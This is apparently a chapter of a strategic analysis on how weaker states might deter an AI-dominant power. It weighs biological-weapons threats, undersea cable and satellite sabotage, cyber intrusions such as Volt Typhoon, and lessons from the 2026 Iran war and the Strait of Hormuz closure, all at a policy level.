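If biological weapons were a poor man's atomic bomb, states should seek them when they can't get nuclear weapons and lose interest in them after acquiring nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, tested this with data on nearly every country from 1945 to 2000. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country will start a weapons programme in a given year if it hasn't already, to see how this chance varied with the country's other weapons programmes. A fuller version of the model also included the country's income, alliances, treaty memberships, borders and domestic unrest.

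Horowitz and Narang found that countries tended to pursue nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together rather than choosing one instead of another. But countries that already had nuclear weapons became much less interested in the other two, and some gave them up. Horowitz and Narang thought this second result fitted well with the popular description of chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

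Poor Toulabi repeated the analysis with his own data on chemical and biological programmes and got a different answer. The table compares the results of the simpler models for starting a biological programme. A figure of 2 means a country in that position was twice as likely as other countries to start one in any given year.

| The country's other weapons | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
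| Pursuing nuclear weapons | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Has nuclear weapons | almost 0 | 0.8 (not statistically significant) |
| Pursuing chemical weapons | 15 | 67 |
| Has chemical weapons | 24 | 29 |

Both studies find that chemical and biological programmes are associated, and in both, the link with nuclear pursuit is no longer significant once the model includes the other factors. They disagree about countries that have nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi attributes the original result to survivorship bias. Five of the nine nuclear states in Horowitz and Narang's data already had biological weapons when they got nuclear ones, so at most four could still start a biological programme. Horowitz and Narang counted 16 countries that pursued biological weapons, or about 9% of those in the study. At that rate, there would be about a 70% chance that none of the four started a programme, even if nuclear weapons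 made no difference.

Poor Toulabi also found that the data file behind the published results left out programmes in seven countries that the article listed. His criticism is convincing, although his own data set is also small, with only six countries that had biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. Neither study can show much about what a state would do if AI made its nuclear weapons useless, because both cover few cases and no state has yet been in that position.

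Poor Toulabi concludes that only the United States and the Soviet Union tried to build biological weapons that could kill on the scale of nuclear ones, and that only their programmes were large and sophisticated enough to do it. Rhodesia and South Africa had rudimentary programmes for assassination and fighting insurgents. Poorer countries were no more likely than richer ones to seek biological weapons, and the only two states that came close to a biological equivalent of the atomic bomb already had nuclear weapons.

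### Threatening the whole biosphere

A contributor to an online AI forum has imagined a far more extreme threat. In this scenario, the United States and China agree on how to share control of superintelligence, leaving every other country permanently subordinate. Several small states respond by creating weapons that could destroy the biosphere, and commit to using them if the two powers go ahead with the agreement or interfere with the weapons. The two powers either try to overthrow these governments and fail to stop the weapons from being released, or give them a share in the agreement. The scenario is speculative, and there is no public evidence that any government has such a plan or could carry it out.

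A threat to use biological weapons would be very hard to believe, because carrying it out would kill the people it was supposed to protect. A subordinate country still has a population, a culture and some hope of improving its position. The officials who controlled the weapon would have families, and any of them could refuse the order or warn the enemy. Other small states would be among the victims, so they would have as much reason as the great powers to stop the attack.

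Supporters of the idea could reply that the damage would be so large that even a tiny chance of it should deter an attack, but the same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose destroying the biosphere counts as a loss of one million units, overthrowing the small state's government is worth 100 units, and an attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the biosphere. The expected loss from attacking is 1,000 units, ten times the gain. But if leaving the state alone carries the same chance, through an accidental or malicious release, restraint is no safer than attacking and the threat deters nothing. If that chance is two in 1,000, the great powers have a strong reason to attack.

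Herman Kahn considered a similar device in 1960, a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy all human life if an enemy took a specified action. He thought it might be frightening and persuasive, but rejected it because nobody could control it once something went wrong. A biological version would probably be worse, since its owner could never test whether it would work or stay contained.

### How far AI could blunt the threat

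AI could help a dominant power discover a biological weapons programme, detect an outbreak sooner, design a treatment and identify the attacker. *Bold New Bioweapons* (Giordano, 2025) recommends using AI to monitor laboratories, supply chains, scientific publications and orders for synthetic genes. It also proposes vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease and better forensic methods for tracing the disease's origin. These measures would be deterrence by denial, but the paper doesn't show that they would work.

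Early detection could make an outbreak of a contagious disease much easier to contain. If cases doubled every five days, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner would mean starting the response with one-sixteenth as many cases. But *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, a 2025 article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, calls reliable and rapid detection "a distant goal". It also argues that AI and genetic engineering are removing many of the obstacles that once made biological weapons impractical, and that the huge variety of possible weapons would make them very hard to detect in advance. Better technology could make both the weapons and the defences more effective. The dominant power would have an advantage because its AI would be much better, but the weaker state would need only one attack to succeed.

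Koblentz reported that developing a vaccine usually took eight to ten years and cost $300–400 million, while turning a disease into a weapon took two or three years. Vaccine development has since become much faster, and scientists produced the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. AI could shorten the design stage further, but companies would still have to test the vaccine and manufacture hundreds of millions of doses.

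Protective equipment depends less on knowing the disease in advance. If a good reusable respirator cost $50, the United States could buy one for each of its 340 million people for $17 billion, about 2% of its annual defence spending. Koblentz is right that biological attack is much cheaper than defence, but a dominant power could afford to spend a hundred times as much as its opponent. People would still need to know when to put the respirators on, and nurses, farmers and power-station workers would have to keep working in them.

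Soldiers and leaders are far easier to protect than everyone else. In December 2002, the US government set out to vaccinate its troops and about 440,000 health workers and other civilians against smallpox. By late 2003 it had met its military target but had vaccinated fewer than 40,000 of the civilians. Soldiers can be ordered to take a vaccine, but civilians can refuse, and many do. About a fifth of Americans never had a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, even after the disease had killed hundreds of thousands of people. A defence that protected 99% of the population would still leave 3.4 million Americans exposed.

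In the earlier example, the threat deterred because there was a 10% chance that a biological attack would be as bad as losing a city. If detection, vaccines and respirators reduced that chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall from 218 units to about 60, and the dominant power would gain by attacking. A government that cared about its people would have to protect the whole country to get that reduction. One that cared mainly about its leaders and armed forces could protect them within months with filtered shelters and early vaccines, and might then dismiss the threat while most of its population remained vulnerable.

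## Threats to cables, satellites and other infrastructure

A government that would never start an epidemic might still be willing to cut a cable or black out a city. Attacks on infrastructure usually kill few people directly, so threats of them are easier to believe than threats of mass killing, which raises w in the earlier inequality. But these attacks also do much less harm, which lowers D. The threat's value depends on whether w or D changes more.

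A dominant power with an economy run on AI would depend on data centres, electricity to run them, and cables and satellites to connect them to their users. Much of this equipment would be on the seabed, in orbit or in allied countries, and no government could guard all of it. Iran's strikes on Gulf facilities in 2026 illustrated the risk to equipment in allied countries. A weaker state's agents or hackers could attack from outside its borders, so a first strike that destroyed every missile silo could miss them.

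### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry about 99% of the data that travels between continents. They have 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly caused by fishing gear and anchors. Repairs usually take days or weeks, though permits, bad weather or a nearby war can delay them for months. Most users never notice a break because operators reroute the traffic. To do serious harm, a saboteur would have to break several cables faster than repair ships could mend them.

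Recent incidents in the Baltic Sea have been much smaller than that. The maritime analytics firm Windward counted at least 11 damaged cables there between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). Investigators have reached different conclusions about whether the damage was deliberate.

In the first case, in October 2023, a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia was damaged. Finnish police believe the anchor of a Hong Kong-registered ship, the *Newnew Polar Bear*, struck it. Hong Kong prosecutors accused the captain of reckless damage, and he pleaded not guilty in February 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese captain pleads not guilty to damage charge* (2026). In November 2024, a Chinese bulk carrier, the *Yi Peng 3*, severed two telecommunications cables. Swedish investigators found no evidence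 of intent, as DW reported, but could not rule it out. The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* adds that China let the investigators board the ship but obstructed their normal procedures. When a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke in January 2025, the Swedish Security Service's *Seizure of suspected ship in the cable damage incident is suspended* (2025) attributed the break to bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

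On Christmas Day 2024, the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables beyond Finland's territorial waters. One was Estlink 2, a power link with Estonia, which was out of service for about six months. A Helsinki court dismissed the charges against three of the ship's officers in October 2025. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the court treated the damage as an "incident of navigation", for which only the ship's flag state or the crew's home countries may prosecute. An appeal court reversed this decision in August 2026, after the officers had left Finland. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. But it found that the crew then falsely told the Finnish authorities that both anchors were secure, sailed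 on and broke four more cables.

The clearest finding of intent came on 5 November 2026, when a Helsinki court jailed the Russian captain and an Azerbaijani crew member of the cargo ship *Fitburg*. The court found that they had deliberately dragged the ship's anchor gear along the seabed for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025. The gear crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two cables, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). The captain received three and a half years and the crew member two years and ten months, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). Both men denied wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal.

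The verdict concerned what two sailors intended, not whether anyone in Moscow gave them orders. Before the verdict, officials from several countries in the region told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. Western officials are more certain that Russia is preparing to cut cables in a war. Two of them told Reuters that Britain, Norway and the United States had interrupted a Russian exercise in the Arctic in spring 2026. Russian submersibles were practising with a new technology for disabling cables without leaving evidence of who did it. Russia damaged no cables during the exercise, and British and Norwegian officials took their findings to Moscow, hoping to make Russia hesitate.

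In June 2025, a court in Tainan, Taiwan, also convicted the Chinese captain of the *Hong Tai 58* of deliberately damaging a cable that February and sentenced him to three years in prison. The best-known cable break in the Red Sea was probably accidental, though it happened during a war. In February 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* with a missile, and American officials concluded that its trailing anchor had probably cut three cables before the ship sank. A Hong Kong telecommunications company estimated that the breaks affected a quarter of the traffic on that route. Further cuts in September 2025 slowed internet services in South Asia and the Middle East, and the cable industry's international body thought a commercial ship's anchor was the likely cause.

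Unclear responsibility helps a state that wants to do damage without being punished. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks someone might catch it, and that AI could make some attacks very hard to trace. But a state that wants to deter an attack has to make its opponent connect the damage with a demand. Cables are damaged by accident three or four times a week, so if the state cuts them secretly, its opponent may think a ship's anchor was responsible. If the state announces the threat in advance, its opponent may treat the next accident as an attack.

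### How spare routes reduce the damage

Suppose ten equal cables connect the dominant power to its overseas users, and it would lose 10 units a day if all ten were cut. A weaker state cuts eight of the cables at once, and repair ships restore one every five days. If the dominant power needs all ten cables, it starts with 80% of its traffic missing, waits 40 days for full service and loses 180 units. If any five cables could carry all the traffic, it starts with 60% missing, recovers in 15 days and loses 60 units.

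In the earlier example, overthrowing the weaker state's government was worth 100 units to the dominant power. If the saboteurs have a 90% chance of surviving the first strike and an 80% chance of then acting, the dominant power's expected loss from sabotage is about 130 units without the spare capacity and 43 with it. Laying more cables can therefore bring the expected loss below the gain and remove the deterrent, even if the dominant power finds none of the saboteurs.

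Other kinds of supply can also provide a backup. The operator of the pipeline damaged in 2023 expected repairs to take at least five months, and Finland relied on liquefied natural gas imports instead, according to The Sun Daily's *Chinese captain denies damaging Baltic Sea gas pipeline* (2026). Taiwan's Matsu islands had a much weaker backup in February 2023, when both of their cables to Taiwan broke within a week. About 14,000 residents had to use a slow link for around 50 days. Taiwanese officials suspected two Chinese ships but found no evidence of intent.

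A dominant power would resemble Finland much more than Matsu. It could also use AI to watch shipping. Windward counted 13,079 vessels moving slowly over or near infrastructure in the North Sea in 2025, up 52% in a year. That is about 36 a day, which is too many for patrol ships to follow, but software could easily sort through them.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

Satellites are a more promising target, because one weapon could damage thousands of them. In July 1962, the United States exploded a nuclear device 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion crippled about a third of the 22 satellites then operating, according to Olivia Salembier, a NATO defence official writing in the collection by Ahmed and colleagues. By May 2025, more than 12,000 satellites were active.

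A nuclear explosion in space would damage nearby satellites through a burst of heat and electromagnetic energy rather than a shock wave, because there is no air to carry one. It would also blind optical sensors pointed towards it. Earth's magnetic field would then trap much of the radiation for weeks or months. Satellites passing through this radiation would wear out much sooner than usual, whichever country owned them, and most have no special protection against it.

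The White House confirmed in February 2024 that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but said it had not deployed one. American officials later said the weapon was designed to carry a nuclear device. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban. Analysts link the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched a few weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Salembier thinks the satellite is probably a mock-up of the weapon. In April 2025 it appeared to be spinning out of control, which may mean it had stopped working.

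Large constellations protect well against weapons that hit one satellite at a time. The United States launched 2,221 satellites in 2024, or about six a day, so it could replace 100 lost satellites in about 17 days. Salembier argues that a nuclear weapon would defeat this approach, because the radiation would reach the whole constellation and damage the replacements too. The United States has over 8,000 satellites, and replacing them all at the 2024 rate would take more than three and a half years. A dominant power with much cheaper rockets might launch ten times as many satellites a year and replace them all in about four months. It would probably have to wait for the radiation to fade or build radiation-resistant satellites, but it could design these in advance.

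Russia would lose its own satellites too. It depends on them less than the United States does, and a poor state with almost none would lose very little directly. But the explosion would also hurt neutral countries, including China and India, and American officials have discussed the Russian programme with both. A weaker state that hoped for help from either country would have good reason to hesitate.

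Suppose the explosion would do 1,000 units of harm to the dominant power, a fifth as much as losing a city. If the weapon has a 30% chance of surviving a first strike and the weaker state has a 70% chance of using it, the expected loss is 210 units, which is enough to deter the attack in the earlier example. If tougher satellites and backup cables cut the damage to 400 units, the expected loss falls to 84, too little to deter it.

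The 30% may be too high for a weapon already in orbit. A satellite can't hide the way a submarine can, and telescopes and radar could track it every day. Salembier expects the weapon's owner to face pressure to use it before losing it. The dominant power would also find it hard to respond calmly to any attack on its satellites, since some carry both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders. An attack meant only to disrupt conventional forces might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

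### Volt Typhoon

Chinese hackers have already positioned themselves inside American computer networks, much as Cold War planners feared an enemy would plant smuggled bombs. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of several American organisations that provided communications, energy, transport and water services. The hackers had been inside some of the networks for at least five years. Because the group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

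China publicly denies any involvement. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American delegation took this as an admission and a warning. If the delegation was right, China made a hidden threat known without publicly admitting to it.

When the United States found the intrusions, it warned the affected industries, removed the hackers where it found them and complained to Beijing. The discovery didn't start a war, though finding a planted nuclear bomb might have. A weaker state can therefore place many such intrusions at much less risk than it would run by planting bombs, but it loses access as the defender finds them. If a state has access to 100 networks and the defender has a 20% chance of finding each intrusion in any year, 64 will remain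 after two years. If AI raises that chance to 70%, only nine will. Hackers also tend to reuse their methods, so discovering one intrusion may expose many others, the same common-mode failure that threatens hidden weapons.

Cyberattacks have also done less lasting damage than many people feared. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and the power companies restored it within about six hours. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more damage to Ukraine's power system than any cyberattack. A simultaneous attack on hundreds of utilities would be much worse, because engineers could not restore power at all of them at once, but nobody knows whether such an attack would work.

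### Whether AI favours the attacker

AI made cyberattacks more common in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

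The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kinds, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that AI mainly helps attackers against organisations that neglect their defences, as many water companies and hospitals do.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but they must then fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites one AI company's count of flaws it had found in other organisations' software. By that count, 217 had been fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the people responsible for the software. Until repairs catch up, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders.

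A large AI lead should eventually make the dominant power less vulnerable to cyberattack. It could search its own software for flaws with models that no rival had, write the fixes automatically and require utilities to install them. Its rivals would be attacking with weaker models. The danger is greatest in the first few years, when AI has made attacks easier but old equipment is still in use. A weaker state that wants to rely on cyberattack would have to use the threat during that period.

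### Annoyance and coercion

The table compares these threats as leverage against a dominant power that has prepared for them reasonably well.

| Threat | Damage | Repair | Knowing who did it | Cost to the weaker state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting data cables | Small if there are spare routes | Days to months | Often disputed | Low, unless it needs the same cables | Annoys |
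| Sabotaging power or gas links | Serious but local | Months | May take years | Reprisals | Annoys |
| Cyberattack on utilities | Uncertain, probably brief | Hours to weeks | Possible but slow | Reprisals, and loss of the access it used | Annoys unless very widespread |
| Nuclear explosion in orbit | Very large | Months to years | Fairly clear | Loss of its own satellites and of neutral countries' goodwill | Might coerce |

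European experience supports the judgement about the first two threats. Governments around the Baltic responded to the damaged cables with naval patrols and more surveillance, and continued to support Ukraine. After an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026, Germany closed a Russian consulate. If Russia was behind any of these incidents, it gained little from them.

The destruction of three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 did much more damage, but it is a poor model for coercion. Many Western politicians first suspected Russia. German prosecutors later indicted a Ukrainian who was a special forces officer at the time, though Ukraine denies any role. A dominant power that retaliated within a week might have attacked the wrong country.

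Ukraine has endured years of attacks on its power system without surrendering, which suggests that blackouts may not force a government to give in. But Ukraine is fighting for its survival, while a dominant power would be choosing whether to start a conflict it could avoid. Its voters might tolerate much less disruption for a distant conquest or a better trade deal.

Sabotage may therefore be most useful for deterring small demands, which nuclear threats deter poorly. A government that would almost certainly not destroy a city over the earlier trade concession, worth 10 units, might well cut cables over it. With spare routes, the dominant power loses 60 units when the eight cables are broken, so a 17% chance of sabotage would make the demand unprofitable.

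The dominant power could raise that figure by threatening reprisals. If every act of sabotage harmed the weaker state more than the concession would, its government would have little reason to carry one out, and the chance of sabotage might fall well below 17%.

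## Iran against the United States, 2026

The 2026 Iran war shows more clearly than any other recent war how much a weaker state can still hurt a stronger one after losing most of its ordinary defences. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran had worse AI and weaker surveillance than its attackers, and its air force couldn't stop them, so it attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and about 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through it before the war. In early December the fighting had not ended and the strait was only partly open.

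### Nine months of fighting and talks

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior commanders. American and Israeli planners had led Iran to think that no attack was imminent, so its officials were still meeting in person. The strikes hit three of these meetings within half a minute. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who control most of its missiles, warned ships by radio to stay out of the Strait of Hormuz, and on 4 March Iran declared it closed.

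A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed and the United States started blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. On 17 June, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades. Negotiators then met in Doha but made no progress on Iran's nuclear programme. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran wanted international recognition of its control over the strait and planned to charge tolls from mid-August.

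The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked three commercial ships. American aircraft bombed 80 targets, and on 14 July the United States resumed its blockade and Trump dropped his idea of a US charge on ships using the Strait of Hormuz, according to NPR's *Trump scraps his Hormuz shipping charge idea* (2026). By August, his administration seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping that Iran would later make concessions on its nuclear programme (Al-Monitor, *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on*, 2026). In September, negotiators in New York explored a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

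Trump rejected an Iranian ceasefire proposal on 26 September. On 8 October, he said the United States would not resume strikes before the midterm elections on 3 November, but American forces carried out small strikes the day before the vote. Washington spoke of progress in early November, but Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, rejected the latest American proposal and demanded reparations and an end to the blockade. In late November, Iran was still attacking tankers and American positions in the Gulf, and the blockade was still in force.

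### AI and the hunt for launchers

By early April, the campaign had hit more than 12,300 targets, according to Rediff's *US intel report counters Trump on Iran's missile capability* (2026). That is about 350 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were sorting large amounts of data in seconds, while people made the final decisions about what to strike. The chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells targeting software to the US military, said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation in which AI played a central role. Palantir has an interest in that claim, and no public count shows how many targets AI found that analysts had not already listed.

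Fast targeting also did not prevent deadly mistakes. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, but the US government disputes this. Nobody has publicly established whether AI helped select the school as a target.

Estimates of how many launchers survived varied widely. In early April, US intelligence thought Iran still had about half of its missile launchers and half of its drone capability (Kogan 2026, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*). The launcher count included those that bombing had buried but not destroyed. Israeli officials left those out and estimated that about 25% still worked, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. The two estimates are compatible if about a quarter of the launchers were buried but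 intact.

A month later, a US official said Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran had reopened nearly all of its underground stores, repaired damaged missiles and finished some that were almost complete when the war began. Trump said the same week that Iran had only 18% or 19% of its missiles left. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* cited a *New York Times* report that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait.

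Iran appeared to have lost 50 of every 100 launchers according to the April figures, but only 25 according to the May figures. If both describe roughly the same launchers, about half of the apparent losses were temporary or had never happened. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* similarly concluded that Trump and his advisers had overestimated the damage and underestimated how quickly Iran would recover.

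The launchers were hard to destroy for much the same reason as Iraq's in 1991. American intelligence sources quoted by KQ2 said that Iranian crews were difficult to track because they moved after firing. American and Israeli aircraft bombed tunnel entrances and the bulldozers Iran used to reopen them. Many of the coastal missiles that threatened shipping survived because commanders had left them for later while the campaign concentrated on other targets, and better AI can't destroy weapons that commanders haven't chosen to attack.

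Bombing did more to keep Iran from firing than to destroy its launchers. By one analyst's count, Iran launched 480 ballistic missiles and 720 drones on the first day of the war, and about 40 missiles and 60 drones a day by 10 March, a fall of 92% in each. Some of the decline may have come from Iran saving its weapons. Such a fall is a large military success against conventional missiles, but 40 missiles a day would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads.

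Iran also rebuilt. It probably added Russian-made weapons during the spring truce, according to intelligence assessments reported in the South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026). In October, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* reported that Iran had kept key weapons factories. By mid-November, Iran had about half of its pre-war missile arsenal, according to i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026).

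Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) noted that the American estimate behind that report was 1,500 to 2,500 missiles and that officials had low confidence in it. The estimate therefore had a range of 1,000 missiles after nearly nine months of intense surveillance. A president considering a disarming strike against a nuclear state would need to know the number almost exactly. The campaign destroyed perhaps a quarter to a half of the launchers in five weeks, far below the success rate of about 99.8% needed in the earlier example of 20 hidden weapons.

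### Interceptors, bases and data centres

Air defences stopped most of what Iran fired. The United Arab Emirates said that in the first two days it detected 541 Iranian drones and shot down 506, or about 94%. The other 35 fell inside the country.

Intercepting Iranian attacks was expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so a defender who uses one Patriot per drone spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. The real ratio was less lopsided because defenders also used cheaper weapons against drones and kept many Patriots for ballistic missiles. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the United States used about 65% of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors between February and July. At $4 million each, those roughly 1,500 interceptors cost about $6 billion, which is under 1% of annual American defence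 spending.

Replacing them was the bigger problem, because it would take almost two and a half years at the 2025 production rate of about 620 a year. By early August, the United States had also reportedly used about 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of the shortage. This supports the view that factory output will limit an AI-assisted military build-up, at least until AI changes how factories work.

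The drones and missiles that got through damaged 274 structures at 24 American military sites in the Middle East during the first six months, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of satellite images. Estimates of the cost range from $5 billion to $15 billion, on top of the $48.3 billion that the Pentagon said it had spent on the war by November. The Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths by late October.

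Iran also hit computing infrastructure. Amazon said in early March that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby explosion had damaged a third in Bahrain. There was little doubt about who was responsible, unlike with the cable breaks in the Baltic. The attacks interrupted cloud services in the region but did no known harm to American AI development, because companies train their most advanced models elsewhere. A dominant power that moved much of its computing to the Gulf for cheap energy would have more to lose.

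### Why interception did not reopen the strait

Tanker traffic through the strait fell almost to zero, although the strait was still legally open to international shipping. A government can call an air defence successful if it stops 94% of an attack on a city, but a shipowner has to decide whether to send a crew and ship past the remaining 6%. Interceptors also don't protect ships from mines. Insurers withdrew an important form of cover from 5 March, and crews gained the right to refuse the voyage.

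Suppose Iran fires ten drones or missiles a day at tankers in the strait, and each one that gets past the defences hits a different ship. The table shows the chance that a given tanker is hit on one passage.

| Share intercepted | 50 tankers a day | 10 tankers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

Each passage becomes more dangerous as traffic falls, because Iran can aim the same number of weapons at fewer ships. Some owners who would have accepted the risk in a busy strait therefore stay away, which raises the risk for the ships that still sail.

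The expected financial loss is small. A large tanker carries about two million barrels, worth $200 million at $100 a barrel, and the ship might be worth another $100 million. If a hit destroys a fifth of the combined value on average, a 1% risk of being hit means an expected loss of $600,000 a voyage, or 30 cents a barrel. Oil buyers could easily pay that. But a sailor who made 20 passages a year at the same risk would have an 18% chance of being aboard a ship that was hit. Insurers also can't set a reliable price when Iran might fire ten weapons tomorrow or 100.

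The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had effects far beyond the Gulf. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126. Pipelines that avoid the strait could carry only about nine million barrels a day, less than half the normal flow. Up to 30% of the world's traded fertiliser normally passes through the strait, and the closure came just before spring planting in the northern hemisphere. In late March, Iran agreed to a UN request to let fertiliser and humanitarian cargo through.

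Iran also let through ships from countries it considered friendly, including China, India and Pakistan. Guarding the strait let Iran choose whom to hurt most, which it couldn't have done with an epidemic or a nuclear explosion in orbit. But Iran couldn't spare its friends from higher oil prices.

Traffic partly recovered as shippers and the US Navy found ways to reduce the risk. In *The Limitations of Hard Power in Iran* (2026), Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in June that as many as 15 tankers a day were slipping through the strait without lights or tracking signals, compared with more than 50 a day before the war. US Central Command said in late October that the navy had escorted over 1.5 billion barrels of oil through the strait since June. That averages at least ten million barrels a day, or at least half the pre-war flow. The shipping analysts at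 Kpler estimated that the flow in mid-October was 82% of its pre-war level, including oil transferred between ships just outside the strait. British naval monitors still counted about 70% fewer vessels than before the war, probably in part because many were hiding their positions.

Iran responded with more attacks. Twelve vessels reported attacks in the week of 5–11 October, the most in any week of the war until then, and oil rose above $100 again. In the second half of November, Iranian weapons hit at least 15 commercial ships that were trying to leave under American protection. Iran's leverage was declining over time, and it had to use more force to achieve the same effect.

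### Retaliation without central control

Iran kept retaliating after Khamenei's death because it had prepared to fight without its leaders. In *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026), Pnina Shuker and Andrew Milburn trace this to a doctrine called mosaic defence, which the Revolutionary Guards formalised in 2005. It spreads command among many subordinate units so that killing the top leaders doesn't paralyse the rest. This form of pre-delegation worked as intended against one of the most successful attacks on a country's leadership in modern history.

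But it also made the retaliation harder to stop. On 7 March, President Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for strikes on their territory, blamed poor communication in the ranks and said Iran would not target them unless they were used to attack it. The strikes continued. According to one report in April, Iran had lost track of some of the mines it had laid and so couldn't fully reopen the strait. A state that can't call off its attacks has less to offer in negotiations, because its opponent can't be sure that making concessions will end the harm.

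### The uranium stockpile

In June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That is close to weapons grade and would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran afterwards refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Much of the uranium was reportedly in an undamaged underground facility.

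The new war left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium unresolved. American aircraft attacked the Natanz enrichment site again in March 2026, and Iran said in June that a draft agreement would let it dilute the uranium inside the country. In late October, Iran rejected another peace plan and called its nuclear policy unchangeable. There is still no public evidence that the United States has captured or destroyed the stockpile, or that inspectors have accounted for all of it.

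The uranium is a better test than the launchers of whether a small, stationary secret can survive. The United States and Israel had enough access to Iran's leadership to know where its officials were meeting, and they probably had a fair idea of where much of the uranium was. But it lay deep underground, and seizing it would have required troops. Iran couldn't threaten to use the uranium, however, because enriched uranium is not a weapon, and turning it into a bomb would take time and involve activity that Iran's opponents might detect.

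### A threat that failed to deter

Iran's threat to close the strait was well known. Iran had warned of disruption for years and had briefly closed part of the strait in February 2026. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, told Trump that an attack might lead Iran to close it. Trump replied that Iran would probably give in before doing so, and that the US military could reopen the strait if Iran did close it.

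Deterrence failed even though Iran kept the means to retaliate and was willing to use them, because the person who decided to attack expected otherwise. Suppose he saw a 10% chance of closure and thought the navy could end it in a week. He would then have expected the attack to cause 0.7 days of disruption on average. By December, the disruption had lasted more than nine months. Shuker and Milburn cite two officials who said the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to act and could probably have prevented the closure by putting ships in place beforehand.

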